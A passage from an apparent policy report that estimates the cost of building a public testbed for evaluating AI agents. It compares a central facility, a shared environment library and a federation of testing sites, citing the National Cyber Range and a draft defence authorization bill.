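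- Reuse: The environments form 50 families of ten, such as ten shops that use the same sales software. The first in each family costs $339,000, and each of the other nine costs 20% as much.
- Yearly replacement: The testbed replaces a fifth of its environments each year at the same average cost.
- Automation: Building accounts for 60% of the cost and checking for 40%. Language models cut the cost of building by three-quarters but don't reduce the cost of checking.

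With reuse, the first set costs:

50 × $339,000 + 450 × $67,800 = $47.5 million

Automation then lowers each environment's cost to 55% of the original. The five-year totals below include the first set and four years of replacement.

| Assumptions | First set | Each later year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse or automation | $169.5 million | $33.9 million | $305.1 million |
| Reuse | $47.5 million | $9.5 million | $85.4 million |
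| Reuse and automation | $26.1 million | $5.2 million | $47.0 million |
| Reuse and automation, replacing half each year | $26.1 million | $13.1 million | $78.3 million |

Reusing environments saves the most money, but how much it saves depends on the work needed to adapt each one. If an adapted environment cost half as much as a new one, instead of a fifth, the first set would cost $93.2 million before automation. Families of very similar environments are cheaper but test a narrower range of behaviour.

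Automation can save only part of the remaining cost. Even if language models built everything for free, checking the first set would still cost $19.0 million. Cutting the checks would save more money, but then nobody would know which environments were broken.

The environments also need people to look after the computers, supervise risky runs and help users. Forty people at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $50 million over five years. That is more than the environments themselves would cost with reuse and automation, and it brings the total to $97 million. A budget for only the first set of environments would cover little more than a quarter of that total.

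At commercial prices, 500 website copies would cost $10 million at $20,000 each, while 500 copies of complex products would cost $150 million at $300,000 each. Twenty tasks per environment would add between $2 million and $20 million. The estimate with reuse and automation averages $52,000 per environment, which falls between the two prices per copy. The commercial range is too wide to confirm that estimate, but it suggests that the choice of what to copy can affect the total cost more than the number of copies does.

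If the $20,000 price per website copy is for non-exclusive sales, 100 exclusive copies would cost $8 million to $10 million instead of $2 million. The testbed could save money by buying shared copies and keeping only its own tasks secret.

### One site, a shared library or a federation?

The National Cyber Range needed special buildings partly because it handled military secrets and hazardous code. Many agent tests involve neither, so a public testbed has more choice about where to run them.

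| Design | How it works | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central facility | Staff test agents on equipment they control | Secret tests and dangerous abilities | Queues and dependence on one operator |
| Shared software library | Users download environments and run them on their own computers | Research, practice and routine checks | Solutions leak, and nobody supervises the runs |
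| Federation | Each owner keeps its environments and tests agents under common rules | Data and equipment that can't leave their owners | Members must agree on access, scoring and liability |

A central facility makes it easiest to keep tests secret and to stop an agent that misbehaves, but it can also tie the government to one company. The National Cyber Range was in a building that Lockheed Martin owned, and officials said this made it "virtually impossible" for anyone else to operate the range. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin receives National Cyber Range contract extension no open competition period* reported that a new operator would have needed at least 24 months to complete accreditation. A government can reduce this risk by owning the site, the software and the records of how staff set everything up.

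A shared library avoids most of the queue and can prevent much duplicated work. If ten agencies each bought the same 30 complex products at $300,000 apiece, they would spend $90 million. One shared set would cost $9 million, plus maintenance, if the licences allowed all ten to use it. The company Prime Intellect already runs an open collection called the Environments Hub. A public library would need paid curators to repair or remove bad environments, since users may not realise that a task is impossible because its builder made a mistake.

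Scores from a library are hard to trust if the developer ran the test itself, because it could have given its agent extra attempts, changed the tools or left out failures. A library is therefore better for finding problems than for certifying that an agent is safe.

A federation is useful where a copy would leave out something important or expose private data. A hospital, for example, could test an agent on its own records and send only the score to the testbed. This is simpler than a joint military exercise, in which several ranges have to exchange data during the event. But the hospital would need staff who can run the test properly, and outsiders would need a way to check the score without seeing the records.

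A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would provide part of what a federation needs. It would require the Test Resource Management Center to list the country's test facilities that the Pentagon could use, including those of universities and companies. Each entry would describe the equipment and give a contact for booking it. The Center would have to create the list within 180 days and update it at least once a year.

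Such a directory could help a tester find a suitable facility, but wouldn't make an agent built for one facility work at another. According to the Department of Defense, the Pentagon's distributed testing programme also supplies common software, develops interface standards and helps with security approval. A federation of agent testbeds would need its own versions of these, including a standard way for agents to use tools and a shared format for recording their actions.

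One testbed could combine the designs. It might publish 400 of its 500 environments in a library, keep 80 at a central site for secret or dangerous tests, and leave 20 with hospitals and other owners of sensitive data. If the public and secret environments used the same mail program, staff could correct a fault in the secret version after a researcher found it in the public one.
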